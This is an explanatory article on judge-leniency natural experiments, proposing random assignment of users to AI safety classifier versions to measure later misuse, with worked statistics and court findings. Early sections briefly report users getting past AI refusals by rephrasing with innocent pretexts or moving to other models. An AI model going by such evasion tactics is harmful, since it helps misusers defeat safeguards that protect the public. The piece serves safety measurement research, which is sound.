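# Random assignment of users to AI safety classifiers and model versions as a natural experiment on later misuse

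## The question, and why comparing blocked with unblocked users does not answer it

A natural experiment is a situation in which chance or an outside event, rather than a researcher, assigns people to different treatments. In a well-known example, many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are far stricter than others, so two similar defendants can fare differently only because they drew different judges. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey compared trial judges who received their defendants at random, and found that the most severe imprisoned 57.7% of those convicted while the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%. Economists have since used gaps like this to measure how detention or a prison term affects people afterwards. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies that use this method, on foster care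 and patents as well as jail.

AI companies also treat similar users differently. They run safety classifiers, separate automated systems that score requests or answers and trigger a block, a warning or a switch to another model. Companies revise both the classifiers and the AI models, and may run several versions at once. If something close to chance decides which version a user gets, comparing users on stricter and more lenient versions is a natural experiment that might show whether a safeguard changes what people do next. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study. The measured results come from courts and social media, and for AI services there is only a design that someone with the right data could carry out.

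### What people do after a block

When a safeguard stops a harmful request, the user who made it can give up, rephrase, return later or go elsewhere. Threat reports from AI companies include an example of each.

A hacking group asked Google's Gemini model for code to build a denial-of-service tool, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Gemini declined and the group abandoned the session, according to Computer Weekly's coverage of a January 2025 Google report. Other people try again after a refusal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes some who came back with an innocent pretext and got an answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a repeat offender, a covert influence operation probably of Russian origin, used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other AI models.

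OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest case of a user going elsewhere after a refusal. The model refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on the wider programme, and these suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. Moving to another account, model or provider after being blocked is called displacement.

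These cases show that all four reactions occur, but not how common each one is, because investigators write up the striking cases and a person who quietly drops a bad plan leaves nothing to write up. The reactions are also hard to classify, since a group that closes a Gemini session appears to have given up even if it opens a rival's product ten minutes later. Nobody knows what the person in any of these cases would have done if the model had answered. The refusal may have delayed the campaign against the prime minister by some weeks and lowered its quality, or it may have had no effect.

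The question is how much a safeguard, such as a block, raises or lowers later misuse, if at all. Later misuse means harmful or rule-breaking use by the same person after the safeguard has acted, on the same service or anywhere else.

### Figures that answer other questions

Companies do publish numbers about their safeguards, and it is easy to read them as answers to this question.

Some published figures measure how well a classifier sorts requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. A fallback happens when the classifier flags a request and a less capable model answers it. Most of the fallbacks that disappeared were false positives, in which the classifier flags a harmless question, such as one about a lab result. The 85% figure does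 not measure what users do after a fallback. Social media research has had the same gap. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) note in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that automated moderation is usually judged by precision, the share of flagged items that really break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. They proposed also judging such systems by how users behave afterwards.

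Other figures measure how often a model's outputs violate policy. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about one in 2,100 that would. The estimate covers the model alone, without the other protections around it. It counts a refusal the same way whether the person then gives up or gets an answer from another model.

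A classifier's accuracy does not determine how much it reduces misuse. Even a classifier that never made a mistake would not reduce misuse overall if everyone it blocked got the same help from a competitor within the hour. One that often made mistakes might still reduce misuse by deterring people.

Some studies come closer to the question by measuring how users react to refusals or warnings. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, randomly assigned 599 people to AI systems that refused never, seldom or often, with or without an explanation. Participants liked refusals least, even less than false answers that they rated as less accurate. Explanations made rare refusals more acceptable but did not help with frequent ones. Random assignment shows that the refusals caused these differences. But the systems refused because they lacked knowledge, not because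 a request was dangerous, and the study measured only satisfaction. *Safety Nudges* (2026) measured behaviour. An automated judge classified the first message participants sent after a flagged chatbot reply, in one week when the warnings were hidden and in the next week when they were visible. But those warnings were about risks in the chatbot's replies, and they did not block any misuse.

### How a service handles a request

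A block can come from several places in an AI service, and they are easy to confuse from the user's chair.

Each request comes from an account, which links it to that account's earlier requests and offences. On some services, a router then picks the model. The router described in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools it needs and the user's explicit requests. Smaller models take over once a user reaches a usage limit. This routing is far from random because it depends on what people ask and how much they ask.

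The chosen model either answers or refuses, as developers train models to do for some requests. Safety classifiers work separately from that training. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that each look for a particular type of violation during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a classifier's verdict can lead the system to give the main model extra instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, to stop the response. On Fable 5, it can also trigger the fallback described above.

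The provider can then sanction the account. Anthropic's sanctions include warnings and, in severe cases, termination, and the company also tries to stop banned users from opening fraudulent new accounts. One bad request may therefore lead to a refusal, a classifier block and a warning within a few minutes, and any of them might change the person's mind. Researchers have to choose which of these is the treatment before they can estimate its effect.

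### A twentyfold gap that means nothing

The obvious comparison to make with the logs, between users the classifier blocked and users it did not, does not answer the question, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a service has a million users, and in January its classifier blocks at least one request from 10,000 of them. In February, 600 of those 10,000 users (6%) misuse the service, as do 2,970 of the other 990,000 (0.3%). The blocked users are twenty times as likely to misuse the service in February, but this doesn't show that blocking them made them more likely to do so.

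But the classifier did not block these 10,000 users at random. Suppose that 1,000 of them came to the service to do harm, and that the other 9,000 were nurses, students and novelists whom the classifier flagged by mistake. If 573 of the 1,000 misuse the service in February, and the 9,000 misuse it at the same 0.3% rate as unblocked users (27 people), the total is exactly 600. Blocked users would then misuse the service at 20 times the rate of unblocked users, even though the block had changed nobody's behaviour.

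This is selection bias, which arises when the people who receive a treatment already differed from the rest in ways that affect the outcome. It occurs wherever experts decide who receives a treatment. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2026) uses patents as an example. Startups with better scientists tend to submit stronger applications, so examiners grant them more patents, but these startups would have gone on to invent more anyway. Simply comparing startups that received patents with those that didn't therefore makes a patent look more useful than it is.

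In the invented service the block might also have worked well, or backfired, and the logs would look the same:

| Blocked users' later misuse if nobody had blocked them | What the block did | Part of the gap due to who gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | nothing | 5.7 points |
| 9% | lowered misuse by 3 points | 8.7 points |
| 4% | raised misuse by 2 points | 3.7 points |

Every row produces the observed 6% and 0.3%. More data of the same kind would make those two figures more precise but could not show which row is correct.

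Comparing blocked users only with unblocked users of the same country, account age and favourite topics helps a little, but the trait that matters most is intent, which is hard to infer from logs. Comparing blocked users with their own earlier behaviour is unreliable for a different reason. People tend to be blocked at the height of a burst of misuse, and many bursts would have died down anyway.

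### What would have happened otherwise

The rows of the table differ only in a number that no log contains, the rate at which the blocked users would have misused the service without the block. Statisticians handle this by giving each person two potential outcomes. For user i, let Yᵢ(1) be 1 if the user goes on to misuse the service after a block and 0 if not, and let Yᵢ(0) be the same thing for the case in which the request goes through. Then

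effect of the block on user i = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

A value of −1 means the block deters this user, +1 means it provokes misuse that would not otherwise have occurred, and 0 means it makes no difference. Researchers cannot observe the effect for a single person, because each person either meets the block or doesn't. They may be able to estimate an average effect, but they need another group of people to stand in for the missing outcome. The unblocked users in the example are poor stand-ins because hardly any of them wanted to do harm.

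Random assignment produces comparable groups. If a coin flip assigns each account to a strict or a lenient version of the classifier, both groups will contain about the same share of fraudsters, bored teenagers and nurses. They will also be similar in intent and every other unrecorded trait, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The lenient group's later behaviour then shows, on average, what the strict group would have done under the lenient version. Any difference in later misuse that is too large to be due to chance must come from the assignment.

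An experiment could randomize the block itself, letting half of the flagged requests through. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that on social media, such an experiment leaves up content that may hurt other people, and that malicious users could exploit it. The objection is overwhelming when the request is for help with a biological weapon. Randomly assigning users to one of two classifier versions is much easier to defend, provided the company would be content to give either version to everyone. It is also less direct, because only the version is randomized, while whether a request is blocked depends on both the version and the request. Estimating the effect of a block from the effect of the version therefore requires some further assumptions.

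### What an instrument has to satisfy

An *instrument* is a nearly random factor that affects who gets a treatment, which researchers use to estimate the treatment's effect. In bail court, the instrument is the assignment of defendants to judges. On an AI service, it could be the random assignment of accounts to classifier versions.

Random assignment has to affect the treatment, a condition called *relevance*. The New Jersey judges would have met it easily. Chyn and colleagues observe that judges who saw the same information and followed the same formula might not, because it would hardly matter which judge a defendant was assigned. Two classifier versions satisfy relevance if one blocks appreciably more of the same traffic than the other.

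*Random assignment* means that what people are like and how they would respond have no bearing on which judge or model version they get. Assignment is not random in a court where certain judges sit at certain hours or specialise in certain kinds of case, because those judges may see different kinds of defendants. It is also not random on an AI service if the company puts accounts with earlier violations on the stricter version. Often assignment is random only within groups, as when one set of judges covers weekends and another covers weekdays, and researchers then have to make comparisons within each group.

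Even perfectly random assignment does not guarantee the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment under study. Suppose that the judges who detain more defendants are also more likely to appoint lawyers or give stern warnings. A researcher might then attribute to detention a difference in later crime that the lawyers or warnings caused. An AI company violates the assumption if it bundles the stricter classifier with a slower model, because some users will leave over the slowness. Statistical tests can reveal signs of a violation, but the case for exclusion rests mainly on knowing what else differs between the judges or between the versions.

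The last assumption, *monotonicity*, is that a stricter decision-maker sanctions every case that a more lenient one would. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe this as all the judges ranking defendants in the same order and differing only in the cutoff they use. A judge who is harsh on average but lenient on one kind of crime violates the assumption. Comparing that judge with a milder colleague then mixes people who gain a sanction with people who lose one, and if the two groups react differently enough, the estimate can have the wrong sign. Moving the cutoff of a single classifier preserves the ranking, but a retrained version changes it if it passes thousands of homework questions that the old one blocked and also catches a disguised request that the old one missed.

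## How a judge leniency estimate is computed

Suppose that a court assigns 2,000 comparable defendants at random to two bail judges, 1,000 to each. The strict judge detains 60% of them until trial and the lenient judge detains 40%. Within two years, police rearrest 30% of the strict judge's defendants and 34% of the lenient judge's. (These figures are invented.)

The gap of 4 percentage points in rearrests is the effect of assignment, the plain difference in outcomes between the two randomly assigned groups. It is smaller than the effect of detention itself, because most defendants would have got the same decision from either judge. The difference in detention rates, called the first stage, is 20 points. Dividing the first gap by the second gives

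effect of detention = (30% − 34%) / (60% − 40%) = −4 / 20 = −20 percentage points

This is the *Wald ratio*, and the more elaborate estimators below are ways of averaging many such ratios.

### Why the ratio describes only some defendants

If monotonicity holds, the strict judge would detain everyone the lenient judge would, plus some others. Each judge's 1,000 defendants then include about 400 whom both judges would detain, 400 whom both would release, and 200 whom only the strict judge would detain. These 200 are the *compliers*, the people whose treatment depends on which judge they draw.

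For the other 800, the draw changes nothing about detention. By the exclusion restriction it therefore changes nothing about rearrest either. The strict judge's group has 40 fewer rearrests, and all 40 must come from the 200 compliers, which is a drop of 20 points. The rearrests might break down like this:

| | Both would detain (400) | Only the strict judge would detain (200) | Both would release (400) | All rearrests |
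|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge's defendants | 170 | 50 | 80 | 300 |
| Lenient judge's defendants | 170 | 90 | 80 | 340 |

Researchers cannot identify individual compliers, but they can calculate the rearrest rate for compliers as a group. The lenient judge released 600 people, of whom police rearrested 170. The strict judge released 400, of whom police rearrested 80. Subtracting the second group from the first leaves 90 rearrests among 200 compliers, or 45%, when released. The same subtraction among detained defendants gives 50 out of 200, or 25%, when detained.

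A researcher who ignored the judges and compared all detained defendants with all released ones would get a very different answer. Police rearrested 390 of the 1,000 detained defendants and 250 of the 1,000 released ones, so detention would appear to raise the rearrest rate by 14 percentage points. Detention looks harmful in this comparison because both judges detain the people most likely to offend again.

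Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved in 1994 that, under the assumptions described earlier, the ratio equals the average effect among compliers even when the effect differs from person to person. They called this a *local average treatment effect*. The data contain no information about how detention affects the other 800. Randomly assigning detention itself, instead of judges, would reveal the average effect for everybody. As Chyn and colleagues point out, an estimate based on judges would miss many of the people affected by abolishing incarceration, including everyone whom all the judges would have locked up.

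Dividing by the first stage also magnifies any chance error in the rearrest gap, by a factor of five in the example. With 1,000 defendants per judge, the 95% confidence interval around −20 runs from about −42 to +2, so the study could not rule out that detention has no effect on rearrest. With 10,000 per judge, it runs from about −27 to −13. If the judges' detention rates differed by 10 points instead of 20, the study would need four times as many defendants for the same precision.

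### From two judges to many

Real studies usually have dozens or hundreds of decision-makers. Chyn and colleagues' worked example uses bail data from Miami-Dade County, Florida, covering 91,282 cases and 146 judges. The calculation can be pictured as a graph with a dot for each judge, with the judge's detention rate on the horizontal axis and the rearrest rate of the judge's defendants on the vertical axis. The estimate is the slope of the line through the dots, which runs downwards if detention prevents rearrests. With only two dots, the slope is the Wald ratio.

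The dots are comparable only if the judges could have been assigned the same cases. In Miami-Dade a rotating group of judges takes the weekend bail hearings, but some judges work mainly in one court or are never available on certain days. The researchers therefore compare judges only within the same type of court, year and day of the week. The estimate measures a judge's *relative* leniency. A judge who detains 55% of defendants in a felony court where the average is 60% is lenient, while one who detains 50% in a misdemeanour court where the average is 35% is strict, even though the first judge detains a larger share of defendants.

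The standard method for putting this together is *two-stage least squares*. The first stage is a regression that predicts detention from the judge and from the court and time:

Dᵢ = (effect of i's judge) + (effect of i's court and time) + νᵢ

Here Dᵢ is 1 if defendant i is in detention and 0 if not, and νᵢ is everything else that influenced the decision. The second stage is a regression of rearrest on the predicted chance of detention, with the same controls for court and time. The result is a ratio again:

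estimated effect = Cov(Yᵢ, ℓᵢ) / Cov(Dᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Yᵢ is the outcome, ℓᵢ is the relative detention rate of i's judge, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. Using release rates in place of detention rates would not change the estimate, because flipping or rescaling ℓᵢ affects the top and the bottom equally.

With many judges, this formula is a weighted average of the Wald ratios for every pair of judges. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that each pair's weight depends on the square of the gap in leniency between the two judges. If all judges have equal caseloads, a pair that is 20 points apart counts sixteen times as much as a pair that is 5 points apart. The estimate therefore depends heavily on defendants whom very strict and very lenient judges would treat differently.

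Researchers can add further controls, such as a defendant's criminal record, to make the estimate more precise. But they should use only facts that were settled before the judge was assigned. The defendant may later lose a job because of the detention, for instance, in which case controlling for the job loss would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

### How a case's own decision gets into its judge's rate

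Researchers can't observe a judge's true leniency, so they estimate it from the judge's decisions. The obvious estimate, the share of the judge's defendants who were detained, can reintroduce selection bias even when assignment is perfectly random.

If a judge has only five cases, each decision moves the judge's measured detention rate by 20 points. Any judge is more likely to detain a defendant with a violent history, even when that history doesn't appear in the data, and the detention makes the assigned judge look stricter. Defendants with violent histories will therefore tend to have judges who look strict. This makes the measured rate correlated with the defendant's own characteristics, which random assignment was supposed to prevent. With only one defendant per judge, the judge's rate is the decision in that defendant's case, and two-stage least squares gives the same answer as comparing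 detained with released defendants directly.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the size of the problem:

bias of two-stage least squares ≈ bias of ordinary regression / E[F]

Ordinary regression here means directly comparing detained with released defendants. F is the first-stage F statistic, which measures how much the judges' detention rates differ relative to what chance alone would produce, and E[F] is its expected value. If all the judges are really equally strict, E[F] is 1 and the full bias of ordinary regression remains. The rule assumes that unexplained variation is about equally large for all cases and that judges account for only a small part of the variation in detention.

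In the invented court, the direct comparison gave +14 points. If the true effect were −20 points for everyone, that comparison would be biased by 34 points. With an E[F] of 10, two-stage least squares would have a bias of about 3.4 points and give −16.6 on average. With an E[F] of 2, the bias would be 17 points and the average estimate about −3, which a reader could easily mistake for no effect.

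F is often low because it depends on the number of cases per judge. Suppose judges detain half of all defendants on average, and their true detention rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. With 100 cases per judge, E[F] is only about 2. It takes about 900 cases per judge to reach 10. Adding more judges with 100 cases each enlarges the dataset but does not reduce the bias. With two judges and 1,000 cases each, as in the opening example, E[F] is above 80 and the bias is negligible.

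The same flaw makes the standard errors too small. Two-stage least squares then gives an estimate close to the ordinary regression estimate, with a narrow confidence interval, so a researcher may conclude that there was little selection bias.

### Leaving the case out

The remedy is to leave out the defendant's own case and measure the judge's leniency from all of the judge's other cases. If a judge detained three of five defendants, the judge's detention rate is 2/4 for each detained defendant and 3/4 for each released defendant. The decision in a defendant's own case then has no influence on the rate used for that defendant. This procedure is a kind of jackknife, and the estimator is called the *jackknife instrumental variables estimator*, or JIVE. Chyn and colleagues found that over 90% of the studies they surveyed use some leave-out procedure.

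JIVE works well without controls but can fail badly with many controls. The reason can be seen with the same judge, whose five leave-out rates (three of 2/4 and two of 3/4) average 3/5, the judge's ordinary detention rate with every decision included. Averaged over a whole court, the leave-out rates also equal the court's ordinary detention rate. Controlling for the court means subtracting that average from each judge's rate. But the average includes each defendant's own decision, so the subtraction brings that decision back in with its sign reversed, and a detained defendant's judge looks slightly too lenient.

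In a single court with thousands of cases, one decision hardly affects the average. It matters when a study divides its cases into hundreds of small cells by court and date. The derivation by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues implies that, relative to the bias of ordinary regression,

bias of JIVE ≈ −L / (K(E[F] − 1) − L)

where K is the number of judges being compared and L the number of controls. With 100 judges, 50 controls and an E[F] of 2, this comes to −1. JIVE would be as far from the truth as ordinary regression, in the opposite direction, while two-stage least squares would have only half as much bias. With an E[F] of 10 the JIVE bias shrinks to about 6% of the ordinary one.

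Kolesár's *unbiased* jackknife estimator, UJIVE, avoids both problems by estimating relative leniency directly:

ℓ̂ᵢ = z̃ᵢ′ π̂₋ᵢ

The first part, z̃ᵢ, is defendant i's judge assignment after a regression has removed what the court and time predict about it. It contains no detention decisions. The second part, π̂₋ᵢ, contains the judges' effects on detention, estimated from every case except i. Because i's own decision is in neither part, adding controls does not reintroduce it. Both guides recommend UJIVE as the default when there are many decision-makers and controls. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also advise against the common practice of calculating leniency by hand and then entering it into a standard regression, because small differences in how researchers construct the measure can produce large biases.

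Many researchers continue a study only if its F statistic exceeds 10. Chyn and colleagues tested this practice by simulating courts with 100 judges and 100 defendants per judge. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true effect 5% of the time, and JIVE intervals never missed more often than that, however little the judges differed. But when the judges barely differed and the researchers kept only the samples in which F exceeded 10, the intervals missed the true effect nearly half the time. A weak design passes such a threshold mainly by chance, and the same chance variation that inflates the first stage also distorts the estimate. Chyn and colleagues recommend checking only that the first stage has the expected sign, meaning that people who draw judges with higher leave-out detention rates are more likely to be detained.

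### When judges rank defendants differently

So far the calculation has assumed that there are no *defiers*, people whom only the more lenient judge would detain. Suppose the strict judge detains 25% of defendants whom the lenient judge would release, and releases 5% whom the lenient judge would detain. The first stage is still 20 points. Suppose also that detention lowers rearrests by 10 points in the larger group and by 60 points in the smaller one. Compared with the lenient judge, the strict judge prevents rearrests equal to 2.5% of all defendants by detaining the larger group, but allows rearrests equal to 3% by releasing the smaller one. The strict judge's defendants therefore have a rearrest rate half a point higher, and dividing by the first stage gives a Wald ratio of +2.5 points, although detention reduces rearrests in both groups.

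Strict monotonicity rules this out, but it requires every judge to rank all cases in the same order, which is a strong assumption. Patent examiners must consider whether an invention is useful, new and non-obvious, and two examiners may reasonably weigh these criteria differently. Decision-makers also make mistakes. A 2022 study of radiologists by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu attributed about 40% of the variation in leniency to differences in skill.

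With three or more judges, a weaker assumption called *average monotonicity* is enough. It requires that, for each defendant, the judges who would detain that person are at least as strict on average as the judges who would not. For example, three judges with equal caseloads might detain 30%, 50% and 80% of defendants. If the 30% and 80% judges would detain a defendant whom the 50% judge would release, strict monotonicity fails, because a more lenient judge detains someone whom a stricter one releases. But the two judges who would detain this defendant have an average detention rate of 55%, which is above the other judge's 50%, so average monotonicity holds and the defendant still gets a positive weight in the estimate. If only the 80% judge would release a defendant, the two who would detain that person average 40%, so average monotonicity fails and the weight is negative.

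A few negative weights distort the estimate noticeably only if they are large and the people who receive them respond to detention very differently from everyone else. Evidence from panels of judges who decided the same cases suggests that the resulting bias is often small. With only two decision-makers, however, average monotonicity is the same as strict monotonicity, so it is no easier to satisfy when comparing two AI classifier versions.

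### How many draws there were

The uncertainty in a leniency estimate comes from the assignment of judges, so standard errors should reflect the number of separate assignments. If the court assigns a judge separately to each defendant, the usual standard errors are correct. But if one judge takes everyone who appears during a Saturday shift, 10,000 defendants may represent only 200 assignments. Researchers then have to *cluster* the standard errors by shift, which means treating each shift as a unit when they calculate uncertainty.

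Many studies cluster by judge instead, often to be cautious. Both guides argue against doing this routinely. Under random assignment, clustering isn't needed merely because defendants of the same judge may well resemble each other in ways the data don't capture. Unnecessary clustering can make a study look less precise than it is.

When cases are assigned by shift, defendants in the same shift tend to have similar backgrounds, because police may concentrate on one neighbourhood on a particular day. Leaving out only a defendant's own case is then not enough, since the other cases from that shift still carry some of the same information. The leniency estimate has to leave out the whole shift. When Chyn and colleagues did this in the Miami data, the estimated effect of pretrial release on conviction went from −29 to −43 percentage points (95% interval −83 to −3). This method needs several shifts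 per judge, because a judge with only one shift would have no cases left for measuring leniency.

### A test on patent applications

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how much these choices matter by re-analysing data from a 2020 paper by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist to test whether getting a first patent leads a startup to invent more. After the US Patent Office sorts applications by technology, the specialist group responsible for that technology (an "art unit") assigns each one to an examiner almost at random. Many art units, for example, use the last digit of the application's serial number. The researchers therefore controlled for art unit and year, and they did not cluster the standard errors because each application is assigned separately.

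The sample contains 32,514 first applications filed after 2001 and decided by 2013. Examiners approved 65% of them. The researchers dropped about 1,900 others, mostly because each was the only application for its examiner or for its art unit and year, which left nothing to compare it with.

The table gives the estimated effect of an approval on three later outcomes, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The two middle columns use two-stage least squares, one with indicators for individual examiners and the other with the leniency measure from the 2020 paper, which is the examiner's approval rate in earlier periods.

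| Later outcome for the startup | Ordinary regression | Examiner indicators | Earlier approval rate | UJIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies for another patent | 23.4 (0.6) | 23.2 (1.6) | 26.5 (2.3) | 17.3 (5.5) |
| Gets another patent | 22.3 (0.5) | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.0 (2.0) | 25.9 (5.0) |
| Has a later patent that others cite | 16.4 (0.5) | 17.3 (1.4) | 21.0 (2.0) | 18.3 (4.9) |

All four methods give a positive effect of approval on invention, as in the original paper. In every row, the estimate from examiner indicators falls between those from ordinary regression and UJIVE, as expected in theory. For further applications, it is almost identical to the ordinary regression estimate, as if random assignment had removed hardly any selection bias. The earlier approval rate gives a higher estimate than UJIVE in two of the three rows, perhaps because that measure resembles JIVE and has the same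 problem with many controls.

The 95% interval around the UJIVE estimate of 17.3 runs from about 6.5 to 28, which includes all the other point estimates in that row, so the patent data alone can't show that those estimates are wrong. The case for UJIVE rests mainly on the mathematics. The difference in standard errors is much clearer, with UJIVE's about three and a half times as large as those from examiner indicators. A researcher using the older method would therefore have reported far more certainty than the data support.

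The researchers also compared the compliers with the full sample, using a version of the subtraction from the two-judge example. The compliers had slightly more rounds of venture capital before applying (0.16 against 0.12 on average) and made about as many independent claims per application (3.7 in both groups). None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the estimates are probably close to the average effect for all first-time applicants. The largest difference is evidence against that conclusion, though. Among the 3,287 applications that startups also filed in Europe, the European office approved 37% overall but only an estimated 20% of the compliers'. The 20% estimate is imprecise, but applications on which examiners disagree are likely to be weaker than average.

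### What a study has to show

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues end with a five-step checklist, and Chyn and colleagues recommend similar tests. Together they ask for the following evidence:

- The study should describe how assignment actually worked, from rules or interviews with the people who ran it. That description determines which controls are necessary and whether to cluster.
- People who drew strict and lenient decision-makers should have looked alike beforehand. A convenient test is to run the main analysis with an earlier characteristic in place of the outcome, because the result is on the same scale as the estimated effect. In the patent data, seven of eight such tests found no significant difference, and the "effect" of approval on earlier venture capital funding was close to zero.
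- If decision-makers do anything else that might affect the outcome, the study should check whether it goes along with their leniency. A patent examiner also determines how long the review takes, and a quick answer might help a startup whatever the answer is. The estimate survives if the fast examiners are no more lenient than the slow ones, a condition called *average exclusion*.
- Ordinary regression and the leave-out estimate belong side by side, so that readers can see how much selection bias the design has removed. Studies that exclude decision-makers with few cases should also try other cutoffs. The Miami study required at least 200 cases per judge and repeated the analysis with minimums of 50, 100 and 300.
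- Monotonicity has consequences that researchers can test. Under average monotonicity, a judge who is stricter overall should be more likely to detain men, women, first offenders and any other group large enough to examine, at least on average across judges. An estimated share of compliers with some characteristic should not fall below 0 or above 100%. The strict version also implies that two judges with the same detention rate should have the same average outcomes, apart from chance, since they would be detaining the same people.
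- Finally, readers need to know who the compliers are and how they differ from the full sample.

Some of these tests can show that an assumption is broken but not which one. If the defendants of two equally strict judges are rearrested at very different rates, the judges may be detaining different kinds of defendants, or one judge may be doing something else that affects rearrests, such as appointing lawyers more often.

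## What the court studies found and how their assumptions were tested

Studies that use the judge design disagree about how prison affects later offending. *Incarceration, Recidivism and Employment* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that prison in Norway lowers the probability of reoffending within five years by 29 percentage points. *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration* (Mueller-Smith, 2015) found that prison in Texas leads people to commit more crimes, and more serious ones. *Using Random Judge Assignments to Estimate the Effects of Incarceration and Probation* (Green and Winik, 2010) found no detectable effect on rearrest in Washington, DC. Some disagreement is to be expected because the studies cover different people and compare prison with different alternatives, but some may come from violated assumptions.

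### Results on crime, work and conviction

In the Norwegian study, a judge's strictness, measured from the judge's other cases, strongly predicted whether the judge would send a defendant to prison and was unrelated to the recorded characteristics of the case.

Green and Winik followed 1,003 people charged with drug offences in 2002 and 2003. The court divided its cases among nine "calendars", each with its own judge. A coordinator used a mechanical wheel to deal new cases to the calendars in turn, skipping any that had fallen behind. Average prison sentences ranged from 5.1 months on one calendar to 11.9 on another, and the share of defendants who got probation ranged from 29% to 60%. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reran the analysis with the original data. In the main regression, each extra month of prison sentence raises the chance of rearrest within four years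 by 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.4 to +5.6. If the effect is proportional to length, the effect of six extra months could be anywhere from a 9-point drop in the chance of rearrest to a 34-point rise. The study is therefore weak evidence that prison makes no difference to rearrest.

Mueller-Smith's study is far larger, with over 2.6 million court records on 1.1 million defendants in Harris County, which includes Houston. The court clerk's office assigned cases to courtrooms with a bingo-ball machine until the late 1990s and later with a computer. Courtrooms differed in how often they jailed people, with an F statistic of about 15 in felony courts and 20 in misdemeanour courts. For differences in most defendant characteristics, the F statistic was between 1 and 1.4, close to the 1 expected from chance alone. Defendants committed somewhat fewer crimes while in custody,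 but increases after release more than offset this, especially in property and drug crime.

The studies also differ on employment and earnings. Jeffrey Kling's 2006 paper, one of the first judge studies, examined how the length of a prison term affects later earnings. It used state prison records from Florida and federal ones from California and, by Mueller-Smith's account, found no evidence that longer terms did harm. In Harris County, each additional year of incarceration lowered employment after release by 3.6 percentage points. Among felony defendants who had earned a steady income before the charge, a term of a year or more lowered employment by at least 24 percentage points. More recently, Garin, Norris, Pecenco and colleagues got results closer to Kling's in North Carolina and Ohio. A one-year sentence reduced total earnings over five years by 13%, because people earn little in prison,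 but the researchers found no sign of lower employment or wages after those five years.

Studies of bail mostly concern what happens in the case itself. Using data from Miami and Philadelphia, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found in 2018 that release before trial makes a conviction significantly less likely. Chyn and colleagues, using Miami data, found that defendants whose judge had an estimated release rate 10 percentage points higher were 3 points more likely to be released within three days. They estimated that release reduces the chance of conviction by 43 points, which is a larger effect than the 2018 estimate but very imprecise.

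The compliers in Miami help explain why the effect might be so large. Only 28% faced a felony charge, compared with 52% of all defendants, and 5% faced a violent one, compared with 21%. About 97% would be convicted if they stayed in jail. Chyn and colleagues suggest that many people accused of minor offences would rather plead guilty than wait in jail for a trial. Misdemeanour cases took 49 days on average when the defendant was in jail and 152 days when free.

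### Why prison seems to reduce crime in one place and increase it in another

One reason is the time people spend in prison during the study. While in prison, people can't commit most crimes outside it, an effect called *incapacitation*. Suppose police would arrest someone once a year while that person is free. Over four years, a one-year prison term reduces arrests from four to three, even if prison doesn't change the person. If a study finds four arrests with or without prison, prison must have raised the arrest rate after release by a third.

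Green and Winik measured the four-year follow-up from the end of the court case, so their estimate combines incapacitation with any effects of prison after release. Roodman concludes that harmful after-effects probably cancelled out the incapacitation. Counting from release would exclude the prison term, but people with longer sentences are older at release, and people tend to commit less crime as they age. When Green and Winik tried a version of this, the estimated effect of an extra month rose to 3.0 points. Roodman's recalculation gave a median of 2.1 points, with most results between roughly 0 and 7. A study of AI users would have a similar problem if the company suspended some accounts during the follow-up period.

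The compliers also differ from place to place. Jordan, Karger and Neal (2023), in *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions*, studied 70,581 felony cases in Chicago. Among first offenders on whom judges disagreed, prison led to a large and lasting reduction in new charges. Among repeat offenders, the reduction was short-lived and came from incapacitation. The average effect of prison could therefore be very different in a court where most compliers are first offenders than in one where most have long records, even if prison affected each group the same way in both courts. Mueller-Smith points out that Texas imprisons so many people that its borderline defendants may be less dangerous than those elsewhere, which would make prison look less useful there.

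Studies also differ in what happens to the people who avoid prison. A lenient judge might dismiss the case, or might convict the defendant and impose probation. Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2024) examined these outcomes separately for felony defendants in Virginia. They found that conviction without prison caused a large and lasting increase in reoffending compared with dismissal, and that prison reduced reoffending only in the short run compared with conviction without prison.

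This can change the sign of an estimate. Suppose a conviction alone raises reoffending by 10 percentage points and adding prison lowers it by 4. Prison then raises reoffending by 6 points for a defendant whose case the lenient judge would dismiss, but lowers it by 4 for one whom the lenient judge would convict and put on probation. A study that compares "prison" with "no prison" averages the two effects, so its result depends on how common each alternative is among its compliers.

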